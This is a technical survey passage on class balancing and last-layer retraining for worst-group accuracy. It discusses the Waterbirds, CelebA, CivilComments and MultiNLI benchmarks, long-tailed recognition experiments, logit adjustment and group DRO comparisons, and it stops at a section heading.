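# Class Balancing for Worst-Group Accuracy: During Feature Learning or Only When the Last Layer Is Retrained

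## Worst-group accuracy and the two stages at which classes can be balanced

Class balancing means training a classifier so that every class counts equally, however many examples it has. It has long been used when some classes are rare. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, showed that it can also help with a related problem, in which a classifier does well on average but fails on some small part of its data.

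Classes can be balanced during a neural network's main training run, when the lower layers learn what to extract from an input, or afterwards, when an engineer freezes those layers and retrains only the last one. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) credit last-layer retraining with much of the benefit of further training the full network, using a fraction of the computation. Retraining the full network may be impractical for a large language model, so it matters whether balancing classes for the last layer is enough or whether classes must also be balanced while the network learns its features.

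### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and class labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. All examples have the same weight here, so the common kinds of example make up most of the sum and the rare kinds hardly affect it.

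Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset, Waterbirds, on which the consequences are easy to see. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training set they placed 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, and swapped the backgrounds for the rest. That gives 4,795 training images in four groups:

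| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

A group is the set of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. The spurious feature is a property that is correlated with the class in the training data but doesn't define it, in this case the background. The bird's shape is a core feature, since it indicates the class in all four groups. A classifier that predicted the class from the background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on all 240 images in the two small groups.

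Average accuracy hides a failure of that kind. Worst-group accuracy exposes it, because it is the lowest accuracy over all the groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{(y,s)} \; P\big(\hat{Y} = y \mid Y = y,\, S = s\big),$$

with $y$ the class, $s$ the spurious feature and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction of $f$. As Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, point out, this number is also a floor. If the proportions of the groups change after training, in whatever way, overall accuracy cannot fall below it.

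Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM until it converged. It reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the rare images in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

An artificial example from Idrissi and colleagues shows how this can happen. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The spurious feature is less reliable than the core feature, but its scale is four times as large, so the model learns it much faster. ERM used the spurious feature to separate the majority of each class and memorised the minority using the noise. The memorised noise didn't help on new examples, so the minority groups did badly at test time.

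Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how a laboratory trains and selects its models. For plain ERM on Waterbirds, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, report 72.4% with fixed, standard settings, compared with the 60.0% above. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% after trying fifty random combinations of settings and keeping the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Comparisons within one paper are therefore far more reliable than comparisons across papers. The worst group can also have few test examples, which makes its measured accuracy less precise. In CelebA, a dataset of faces described below, the rarest group has 180 test images, so at an accuracy of 70% the standard error from sampling alone is more than three percentage points.

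### The features and the last layer

A classifying network has two parts. Everything below the last layer turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class and converts the sums into probabilities:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\phi(x) + b\big).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer, and $\sigma$ is the function that makes the outputs add up to one. The last layer is much smaller than the rest of the network. ResNet-50, the image network used in most experiments on this question, has 23.5 million parameters (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *The Group Robustness is in the Details*). It produces 2,048 features, so a last layer for two classes needs about 4,100 of those parameters.

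Ordinary training adjusts $\phi$, $W$ and $b$ together. Last-layer retraining adds a second stage that freezes $\phi$, discards $W$ and $b$, and fits new ones on data held out from the first stage. This second stage is plain logistic regression on the features. It can give more weight to a feature to which the old last layer gave little, but it cannot add one that $\phi$ does not compute. For example, a new last layer for a network trained on Waterbirds can use the shape of the bird only if the features contain it as well as the background.

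Imbalance between the classes could in principle do its harm in either part, in $\phi$ or in $W$ and $b$, and the two-stage procedure allows researchers to test the parts separately. They can train the whole network with or without class balancing, and then retrain the last layer with or without it. That makes four combinations:

| | Last layer retrained without balancing | Last layer retrained with balancing |
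|---|---|---|
| Features learned without balancing | no balancing at all | balancing at the cheap stage only |
| Features learned with balancing | balancing at the expensive stage only | balancing at both stages |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to the question because its two entries share the same balanced second stage and differ only in how the network learned its features. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) ran all four combinations on four datasets.

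In such tests, the first stage usually starts from a pretrained model and the second uses a small dataset, and both affect how widely the results apply. For images, researchers begin with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for text with BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. "Feature learning" in these experiments therefore means adapting existing features. In the second stage, LaBonte and colleagues (2023) retrained the last layer on half of each dataset's validation set, which comes to 600 images for Waterbirds and 41,231 sentence pairs for the largest of the four datasets.

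### Subsetting, upsampling and upweighting

There are three common ways to balance classes, and each of them works at either stage.

Before training begins, subsetting randomly discards examples from the larger classes, once, until every class is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, it keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, which removes more than half of the training set.

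Upsampling keeps all the data and changes how often each example comes up. To draw one training example, the procedure first picks a class with equal probability for each, and then picks an example at random from within that class:

$$y \sim \mathrm{Unif}(\mathcal{Y}), \qquad x \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid y),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes and $\hat{p}$ the distribution of the training data. With two classes, an example from a class of size $n_y$ has probability $1/(2n_y)$ of coming up at each draw. A given waterbird therefore appears 3.31 times as often as a given landbird.

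Upweighting leaves the sampling alone and changes the loss to

$$w_y \cdot \ell(f(x), y),$$

with $w_y = \gamma$ for the smaller class and $w_y = 1$ for the larger. The factor $\gamma$ is the class-imbalance ratio, the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. On Waterbirds, a mistake on a waterbird costs 3.31 times as much as the same mistake on a landbird.

The last two methods pursue the same objective. Write $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ for the sizes of the larger and the smaller class, and $\bar{\ell}_{+}$ and $\bar{\ell}_{-}$ for the average loss on each. Since $\gamma = n_{+}/n_{-}$, the average upweighted loss is

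$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(n_{+}\bar{\ell}_{+} + \frac{n_{+}}{n_{-}}\, n_{-}\bar{\ell}_{-}\Big) = \frac{2n_{+}}{n}\cdot\frac{\bar{\ell}_{+} + \bar{\ell}_{-}}{2}.$$

The second factor on the right is the expected loss of an upsampled draw. The first is a constant, about 1.54 for Waterbirds, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. Upsampling and upweighting therefore agree in expectation up to this constant, but individual training steps can differ. With upsampling, a batch of 32 images would contain about 16 waterbirds at normal weight, while with upweighting it would contain about seven, each at 3.31 times the weight.

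With unlimited data, subsetting would be equivalent to the other two methods. Stromberg and colleagues prove this for balancing across groups. Weighting examples in inverse proportion to the size of their group cancels that size out of the expected loss, leaving the loss on data with equal groups, which is also what discarding examples produces. The same cancellation works for classes. On real, finite datasets, the methods differ because subsetting loses information about the larger class, while the other two train the network repeatedly on the same few examples of the smaller class.

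The names for these methods vary from paper to paper. Idrissi and colleagues call subsetting the classes SUBY, and they use RWY, short for "reweighting", for what others call upsampling. Stromberg and colleagues call subsetting "downsampling" and apply it to groups.

### Balanced classes and balanced groups

All three methods can equalise groups as well as classes, but equalising groups gives a quite different result. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes imbalance between classes from imbalance between hidden groups within a class. Class balancing acts directly on the first kind and leaves the group proportions within each class unchanged.

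In Waterbirds, a class-balanced subset has 1,113 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. On average, 1,057 birds in each class appear on the matching background (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water) and 56 on the other, so the background still predicts the class correctly 95% of the time. A group-balanced subset has 56 images from each of the four groups, 224 in all, so the background doesn't help predict the class. Upweighting by group also removes this correlation and keeps every image, but it requires extreme weights. Under Stromberg and colleagues' formula, a waterbird on land would count about 21 times as much as an average image, and a landbird on land about a third as much.

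Group balancing directly targets the spurious correlation, but it requires a label for the spurious feature of every example it balances. Classification datasets already have class labels, but they usually lack labels for features such as the background or a person's gender. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) list money, privacy and fairness among the reasons these labels can be hard to get. Deep feature reweighting, the best-known form of last-layer retraining, needs them only for a small held-out set, which it balances across groups. Class-balanced last-layer retraining uses no group labels and balances the held-out set across classes only.

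### The benchmark datasets

Three more datasets recur alongside Waterbirds. The table gives the make-up of all four training sets, with class ratios from LaBonte and colleagues (2024).

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious feature | Training examples | Class ratio | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, waterbird | background | 4,795 | 3.31:1 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | non-blond, blond | gender | 162,770 | 5.71:1 | 1,387 blond men |
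| CivilComments | non-toxic, toxic | mention of an identity | 269,038 | 7.85:1 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment, neither | negation in the second sentence | 206,175 | balanced | 1,521 entailments with negation |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The imbalance between groups is almost entirely in the smaller class, blond, since the non-blond class has 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Waterbirds, by contrast, has a small group in each class.

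CivilComments is a collection of online comments, some of them toxic. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight identity categories, such as female, black or Muslim. Of the comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. (The class ratio calculated from the group counts is closer to 7.82:1 than to the published 7.85:1, but the difference is negligible.) LaBonte and colleagues (2023) found that ERM was least accurate on toxic comments that mention an identity, although this group, with 17,784 comments, is not the smallest.

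In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence are a strong clue to contradiction because of how crowd workers produced the data. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the rest. Each of the three classes has between 68,600 and 68,900 pairs. MultiNLI therefore has severe group imbalance but almost no class imbalance, so class balancing changes almost nothing at either stage. Agreement between balanced and unbalanced features on this dataset is almost guaranteed and provides little evidence.

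In Waterbirds, the validation and test sets have a different mix of backgrounds from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them, so they put half of each class on land and half on water in these two sets. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. The classes are still unequal, at about 3.5 to 1, but the background carries no information about the class. Retraining the last layer on these images therefore removes the spurious correlation from the second stage even without balancing, and balancing the classes also balances the groups. The other three datasets have no such shift between training and validation data. In some of their experiments, Hill and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out 20% of the Waterbirds training set instead of using the validation set, which keeps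 the original mix of backgrounds.

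## Long-tailed image recognition: learning features first, balancing the classifier afterwards

The two-stage procedure grew out of work on long-tailed recognition, in which a few classes (the head) have most of the training images and many others (the tail) have only a handful each. Benchmarks for this task usually have a test set with equally many images per class, so the score is accuracy averaged over classes. Its complement is the balanced error,

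$$\mathrm{BER}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K} P\big(\hat{Y} \neq y \mid Y = y\big),$$

for $K$ classes. Groups and spurious features do not enter into it. The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and in most of them the networks started from random weights rather than from a pretrained model.

### Balancing late in training

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) proposed deferred reweighting in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. The network trains by ERM until late in the run, and upweighting begins when the learning rate (the size of each training step) drops. All layers keep training, but the steps are then too small to move the weights far. The table gives error rates on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, from which Cao and colleagues removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest.

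| Training | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.6 | 61.7 |
| Softened class weights from the start | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| Upweighting, deferred | 25.1 | 59.3 |
| Upsampling, deferred | 25.5 | 59.7 |

Applying class weights from the start of training gave worse results on CIFAR-100 than no balancing, while balancing late in training improved results on both datasets. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,513 wildlife photographs, deferred reweighting cut the error from 42.9% to 36.3%.

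Cao and colleagues suspected that early balancing damages the features. To test this, they trained networks by ERM, by upweighting and by upsampling on a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had 100 times as many images as the other five. Before the learning rate dropped, they froze the features, fitted linear classifiers to them on part of the balanced validation data, and measured the error on the rest. The ERM features gave the lowest error. This is close to an ideal test, since the second stage was balanced, used held-out data and was the same for all the networks. However, it covers only one small dataset at one extreme ratio, and the features were taken partway through training.

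### Four ways to sample, several ways to refit the classifier

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, completely separated feature learning from classifier training. Their main comparison used ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of between 5 and 1,280 images each. They grouped the classes into many-shot (more than 100 images), medium-shot (20 to 100) and few-shot (fewer than 20).

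They varied the probability of drawing an image from class $j$, which has $n_j$ images:

$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_{i} n_i^{\,q}}.$$

Setting $q=1$ gives ordinary sampling, in which every image is equally likely to be drawn. Setting $q=0$ gives upsampling, in which every class is equally likely, and $q=1/2$ gives square-root sampling. Under ordinary sampling, the largest class of ImageNet-LT is drawn 256 times as often as the smallest. This ratio falls to 16 under square-root sampling and to 1 under upsampling. Progressively balanced sampling moves gradually from $q=1$ to $q=0$ during training.

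When Kang and colleagues trained a whole network (a ResNeXt-50, a relative of the ResNet-50) under each scheme, ordinary sampling had the lowest overall accuracy:

| Sampling, whole network | All (%) | Many-shot (%) | Medium-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.4 | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 |
| Upsampling | 45.1 | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 |
| Square-root | 46.8 | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 |
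| Progressively balanced | 47.2 | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 |

These figures could suggest that balanced sampling yields better features. To find out, Kang and colleagues froze the features and replaced or adjusted the classifier. One method, classifier retraining, fits a new last layer with upsampling, on the same training images as before. Another dispenses with a trained layer: it averages the features of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. A third keeps the old last layer but rescales the weight vector $w_j$ of each class,

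$$\tilde{w}_j = \frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert^{\tau}},$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training had produced longer weight vectors for larger classes, which gave those classes an advantage, and the division reduces it. In a variant of this method, the scaling factors are learned from class-balanced draws. The next table applies all of these to the features from ordinary sampling.

| Classifier on the same features | All (%) | Many-shot (%) | Medium-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) |
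|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 44.4 | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 |
| Retrained with upsampling | 49.6 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 |
| Nearest class average | 47.3 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| Rescaled weights | 49.4 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 |
| Learned scaling | 49.9 | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 |

Few-shot accuracy more than tripled although the features had not changed. The features already held much of the information needed to recognise the rare classes, but the original last layer used it poorly.

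Kang and colleagues also refitted classifiers on the features from the three other sampling schemes. Features from ordinary sampling gave the best results overall and on the medium-shot and few-shot classes. They ran this comparison only on ImageNet-LT and report it in a plot, without a table. They conclude, with suitable caution, that imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features.

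Two further experiments support retraining only the last layer. Doing so gave 49.5% accuracy, while retraining the last block of the network as well gave 48.9%, and retraining the whole network gave 48.8% or 46.3%, depending on the learning rate. Replacing the linear layer with a deeper classifier also lowered accuracy, to 48.0% with two layers and 47.7% with three, so there was no sign that the features held useful information that a linear layer could not use.

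Refitting the classifier also raised accuracy on two other datasets. On Places-LT, a dataset of scene images, Kang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, as later work on worst-group accuracy does. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy from 30.2% to 36.7%, and rescaling it instead raised accuracy to 37.9%. On iNaturalist 2018, rescaling raised accuracy from 65.8% to 69.3%.

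Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *BBN* with a similar design. They trained features with ERM, upweighting and upsampling, then froze each set of features and trained a new classifier on it with each of the three methods. On CIFAR-100 with a class ratio of 50:1, the balanced classifiers beat the ERM classifier on every set of features, and the ERM features beat the balanced features with every classifier. ERM features with an upsampled classifier had the lowest error. In a separate comparison of feature quality, the error was 58.6% with ERM features, 63.2% with upweighted ones and 63.7% with upsampled ones. The ranking was the same when they transferred the features from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from iNaturalist 2017 to iNaturalist 2018.

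They also measured how tightly the features of each class cluster around their average. Balancing loosened the clusters, most of all for the head classes. They attribute this to upsampling making the network overfit the few tail images, and to upweighting distorting the distribution the network learns from.

The order of the stages also mattered. Zhou and colleagues built a network with two branches, one trained on ordinary samples and the other on samples that favour the tail classes, and shifted the emphasis between them during training. Shifting from the ordinary branch to the tail-heavy one gave an error of 17.8% on CIFAR-10 with a 50:1 class imbalance, compared with 22.7% for the reverse order.

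### Why a new last layer can undo class imbalance

A short derivation explains why so much of the repair can take place in the last layer. Take two classes, with $y=1$ the smaller, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be their shares of the training data. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the smaller class for an image with features $\phi$:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid\phi)}{P(y=0\mid\phi)} = \log\frac{p(\phi\mid y=1)}{p(\phi\mid y=0)} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

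Class balancing changes the shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$. It leaves $p(\phi\mid y)$ alone, because it treats all images within a class alike. Only the last term changes, and that term does not depend on the image. Now suppose that the log-odds on the unbalanced data are linear in the features, $w^{\top}\phi + b$. On balanced data they are

$$w^{\top}\phi + b + \log\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1}.$$

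The weights $w$ stay the same, and the intercept rises by the logarithm of the class-imbalance ratio. The increase is $\log 5.71 \approx 1.74$ for CelebA, 1.20 for Waterbirds and 2.06 for CivilComments. If the unbalanced CelebA classifier gives an image a 30% probability of showing a blond person, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying them by 5.71 raises them to 2.45, a probability of 71%. Predicting "blond" whenever the unbalanced classifier's probability exceeds 15%, instead of 50%, gives the same predictions.

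The derivation takes $\phi$ as given, so it shows how a new last layer corrects for the class frequencies, but not whether a network learns features as good from unbalanced data as from balanced data. The frozen-feature experiments address that question.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, apply the same correction to any number of classes. A logit is the score $f_y(x)$ that a network computes for class $y$ before converting scores to probabilities. Logit adjustment predicts

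$$\arg\max_y \; \big[f_y(x) - \tau\log\pi_y\big],$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau=1$ and two classes, this is exactly the shift derived above. If the network's probabilities are right, it gives the lowest balanced error that any classifier can achieve. The idea is older than deep learning. Menon and colleagues trace it to statisticians' corrections for samples in which they had deliberately over-represented a rare outcome.

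They also tested a version that builds the correction into the training loss:

$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)+\tau\log\pi_{y'}}}.$$

In this version the features also develop under the correction. The balanced errors, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
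| Adjusted after training, $\tau=1$ | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjusted after training, best $\tau$ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted in the loss, $\tau=1$ | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Subtracting one constant per class from a finished network's outputs brought most of the benefit. With $\tau=1$, correcting during training was better by 0.3 to 2.1 points, which slightly favours addressing imbalance while the features form. This result is in tension with the finding that balancing harms features. However, the adjusted loss keeps ordinary sampling and does not repeat the tail images, so the harm may come from repetition and extreme weights rather than from correcting for class frequency.

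Menon and colleagues also found a weakness in the rescaling method of Kang and colleagues, which relies on larger classes having longer weight vectors. This was true when they trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not when they used Adam, another common training algorithm. With Adam, rescaling failed to correct the imbalance.

### When the linear model is wrong

If the true log-odds are not linear in the features, the last layer can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on how the examples are weighted. On unbalanced data, logistic regression fits most closely where the larger class is dense. Balancing gives the smaller class more weight, so the best weights $w$ change along with the intercept. Retraining the last layer on balanced data can adjust both, whereas adding a constant to the logits changes only the intercept.

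Logit adjustment also needs accurate probabilities, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. Neural networks are often overconfident. If a network wrongly gives a blond man log-odds of −8 for "blond", adding 1.74 does not change the prediction. Menon and colleagues therefore allow $\tau$ to differ from 1, and the best value cut the error on CIFAR-10-LT by a further 3.5 points. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequencies with the average probability that the model itself assigns to each class. This raised the accuracy of existing methods on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 by between 0.2 and 1.7 points, so the error from using raw frequencies was small.

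Scarcity causes a different problem, which changing the intercept cannot fix. The derivation assumes that $p(\phi\mid y)$ is the same in training and testing, but a network can fit five training images of a class in a way that does not generalize to new ones. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), which adapts large pre-trained models to long-tailed tasks, reports that the features of tail classes remain widely spread on test data.

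### Later evidence on unbalanced features

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) is the strongest challenge to the 2019 findings. It compares ordinary sampling, classifier retraining on features from ordinary sampling, and upsampling throughout. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, classifier retraining was best, as before. On long-tailed versions of two simpler datasets, upsampling throughout was best by a large margin. It reached 90.8% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST-LT), against 65.8% for ordinary sampling, and 80.5% against 45.6% on pictures of clothing (Fashion-LT). Ordinary sampling scored 0% on the few-shot classes of both. Classifier retraining also used upsampling for the last layer but did worse, so Shi and colleagues conclude that upsampling throughout had produced better features.

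Their explanation is that upsampling a few tail images repeats their irrelevant context along with the object. Photographs contain such context, whereas digits and clothes appear on plain backgrounds. To test this, they coloured the digits, giving each head-class image one of ten colours at random and each tail class a single colour. On both head and tail classes, upsampling now did worse than ordinary sampling and classifier retraining.

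The coloured digits are good evidence that repeated context can spoil balanced features. The uncoloured digits are weaker evidence that unbalanced features are poor in general. Shi and colleagues reduced the features to two numbers per image so they would be easy to plot, and trained for only eight epochs (passes through the data). Two numbers give a new last layer very little information to use, compared with the 2,048 that a ResNet-50 supplies. The result still suggests that a network may fail to learn features for rare classes when imbalance is severe and it has little room for them.

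Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested related questions. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, trained whole networks on CIFAR-100-LT at imbalance ratios of up to 100:1. At 100:1, upsampling throughout training lowered accuracy on head, medium and tail classes, which Yuan attributes to overfitting. The smallest class has only five images, and upsampling would repeat each about 22 times per epoch. At 50:1, accuracy fell only on the head and medium classes. Progressively balanced sampling raised tail accuracy from 10.8% to 13.5% and left overall accuracy about the same. These results agree with the case for balancing late, but Yuan measured whole-network accuracy and did not compare frozen features.

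Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks with Balanced Softmax, another name for the adjusted loss above, then froze the features and retrained the classifier on class-balanced batches. Few-shot accuracy rose by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT, 6.9 on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT. Rebalancing the last layer therefore still helps when the first stage has already corrected for class frequency. However, all the features were learned with Balanced Softmax, so the experiment does not compare balanced with unbalanced feature learning.

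Other recent papers dispute that the first stage can ignore imbalance. *Long-tailed Medical Diagnosis with Relation-aware Representation Learning and Iterative Classifier Calibration* (2025) argues that training on the unbalanced distribution biases the features of tail classes. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) keeps the two stages but uses contrastive learning in the first, which trains a network by comparing pairs of images. It also balances the selection of images that the network learns to tell apart. Both proposals change more than how often each class is sampled, so neither overturns the finding on sampling. They show that ordinary ERM need not be the best way to learn features, even if it beats simple class balancing.

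### What accuracy per class leaves out

None of these experiments measured accuracy by group, and a classifier can score well on a class while failing on a group within it. In CelebA's training set, men make up 5.7% of the blond class. With that mix, a classifier that recognised 95% of the blond women and 30% of the blond men would score 91% on the class. That would be a good result on a long-tailed benchmark, but worst-group accuracy would be at most 30%.

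Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are also less imbalanced than ImageNet-LT. Their class ratios lie between 3.31:1 and 7.85:1, and the smallest class in any of them has 1,113 training examples, compared with five in the tail of ImageNet-LT. Upsampling therefore repeats each example far less often. If repetition is what harms balanced features, the advantage of unbalanced features should shrink or disappear on these datasets.

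The intercept derivation also applies to them, but it shows a limit of the correction. In CelebA, the shift adds 1.74 to the log-odds of "blond" for every image, whether it shows a man or a woman. This may correct the prediction for some blond men, but it doesn't change the feature weights. If being male lowers the classifier's log-odds of "blond", it still lowers them by the same amount after the shift.

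## Balancing classes while the whole network trains

In most of the long-tailed experiments, features learned without class balancing did best. In research on worst-group accuracy, balancing the classes throughout training looked like a clear improvement at first.

There is a good argument for balancing classes while the whole network trains. If imbalance keeps the network from learning a feature that a rare group needs, retraining the last layer cannot supply it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports that imbalance at least delays such learning. In its experiments with a small image network on CIFAR-10, the rarer the minority was, the longer the network took to reach 90% training accuracy on it. A training run of fixed length could therefore end before the network has learned much from the rare examples. Giving those examples more weight from the start should shorten the delay.

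According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), weighting each example by the inverse of its class size is also common and helps stop a model from predicting the larger class for every input.

### Class balancing compared with group DRO

The best evidence for balancing early comes from Idrissi and colleagues. They applied upsampling and subsetting to classes and to groups, and compared the results with ERM and two more elaborate methods. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly by ERM, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains on the loss of the worst group:

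$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; L_g(f), \qquad L_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm minimises a weighted sum $\sum_g q_g L_g$ and keeps raising the weight $q_g$ of the groups with the highest current loss. Group upsampling, by contrast, gives every group the same fixed weight.

Every method was tuned with the same search, which tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and ran each combination five times. Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the two text datasets. The search selected the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so it needed group labels even for methods that don't use them in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in per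 cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| Class subsetting | no | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| Group upsampling | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 |
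| Group subsetting | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

Class upsampling had the highest average of the methods that train without group labels. On the three datasets with unequal classes, it gained an average of 3.3 points over ERM using only class labels, more than half of the 5.8 points that group DRO gained with group labels. Group DRO's lead over group subsetting comes entirely from MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too crude there because only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, which makes the spurious correlation mild.

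Most of these gains are small compared with the noise. Class subsetting on MultiNLI removes only about 300 of 206,175 examples, yet its score is 2.7 points below that of ERM. Balancing can hardly have caused that difference, so much of the 3.2-point gain from class upsampling on CelebA could also be due to chance. Idrissi and colleagues tested for significance and found no clear differences among the methods that don't use group labels, except that class subsetting performed poorly on CivilComments. The 6.2-point gain from class upsampling on CivilComments seems more reliable because it is about three times the standard deviation of the ERM runs. For group DRO, *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, two to three points above the figures here.

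Class upsampling was also sensitive to its settings. On CivilComments, the five best combinations of settings had test accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%, compared with 60.4% to 61.3% for ERM. A less thorough search could easily have ended with a class-balanced model worse than ERM.

### Collapse over long training

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) trained networks without such a search. They fixed the settings in advance at values common in earlier work and trained without early stopping until the networks had almost completely fitted the training data. They trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on each of the other datasets, which for CelebA was about three times as many training steps as usual. Their main image network was a ConvNeXt-V2 Base, which has 88 million parameters and a newer design than the ResNet-50. For text they used BERT.

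On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell steeply as training went on, with both class upsampling and class upweighting. LaBonte and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse, and they write on their conference poster that accuracy ended up no better than with ERM. Neither method collapsed on Waterbirds, which has the mildest class imbalance of the three datasets. The collapse on CelebA also occurred with a ResNet and with a Swin Transformer, another type of image network.

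The finding explained why LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had seen worst-group accuracy fall during training on CelebA and CivilComments in their 2023 paper on last-layer retraining. They had upsampled the classes in what they treated as standard training, and the later experiments showed that this caused the fall.

### Overfitting to a few recurring examples

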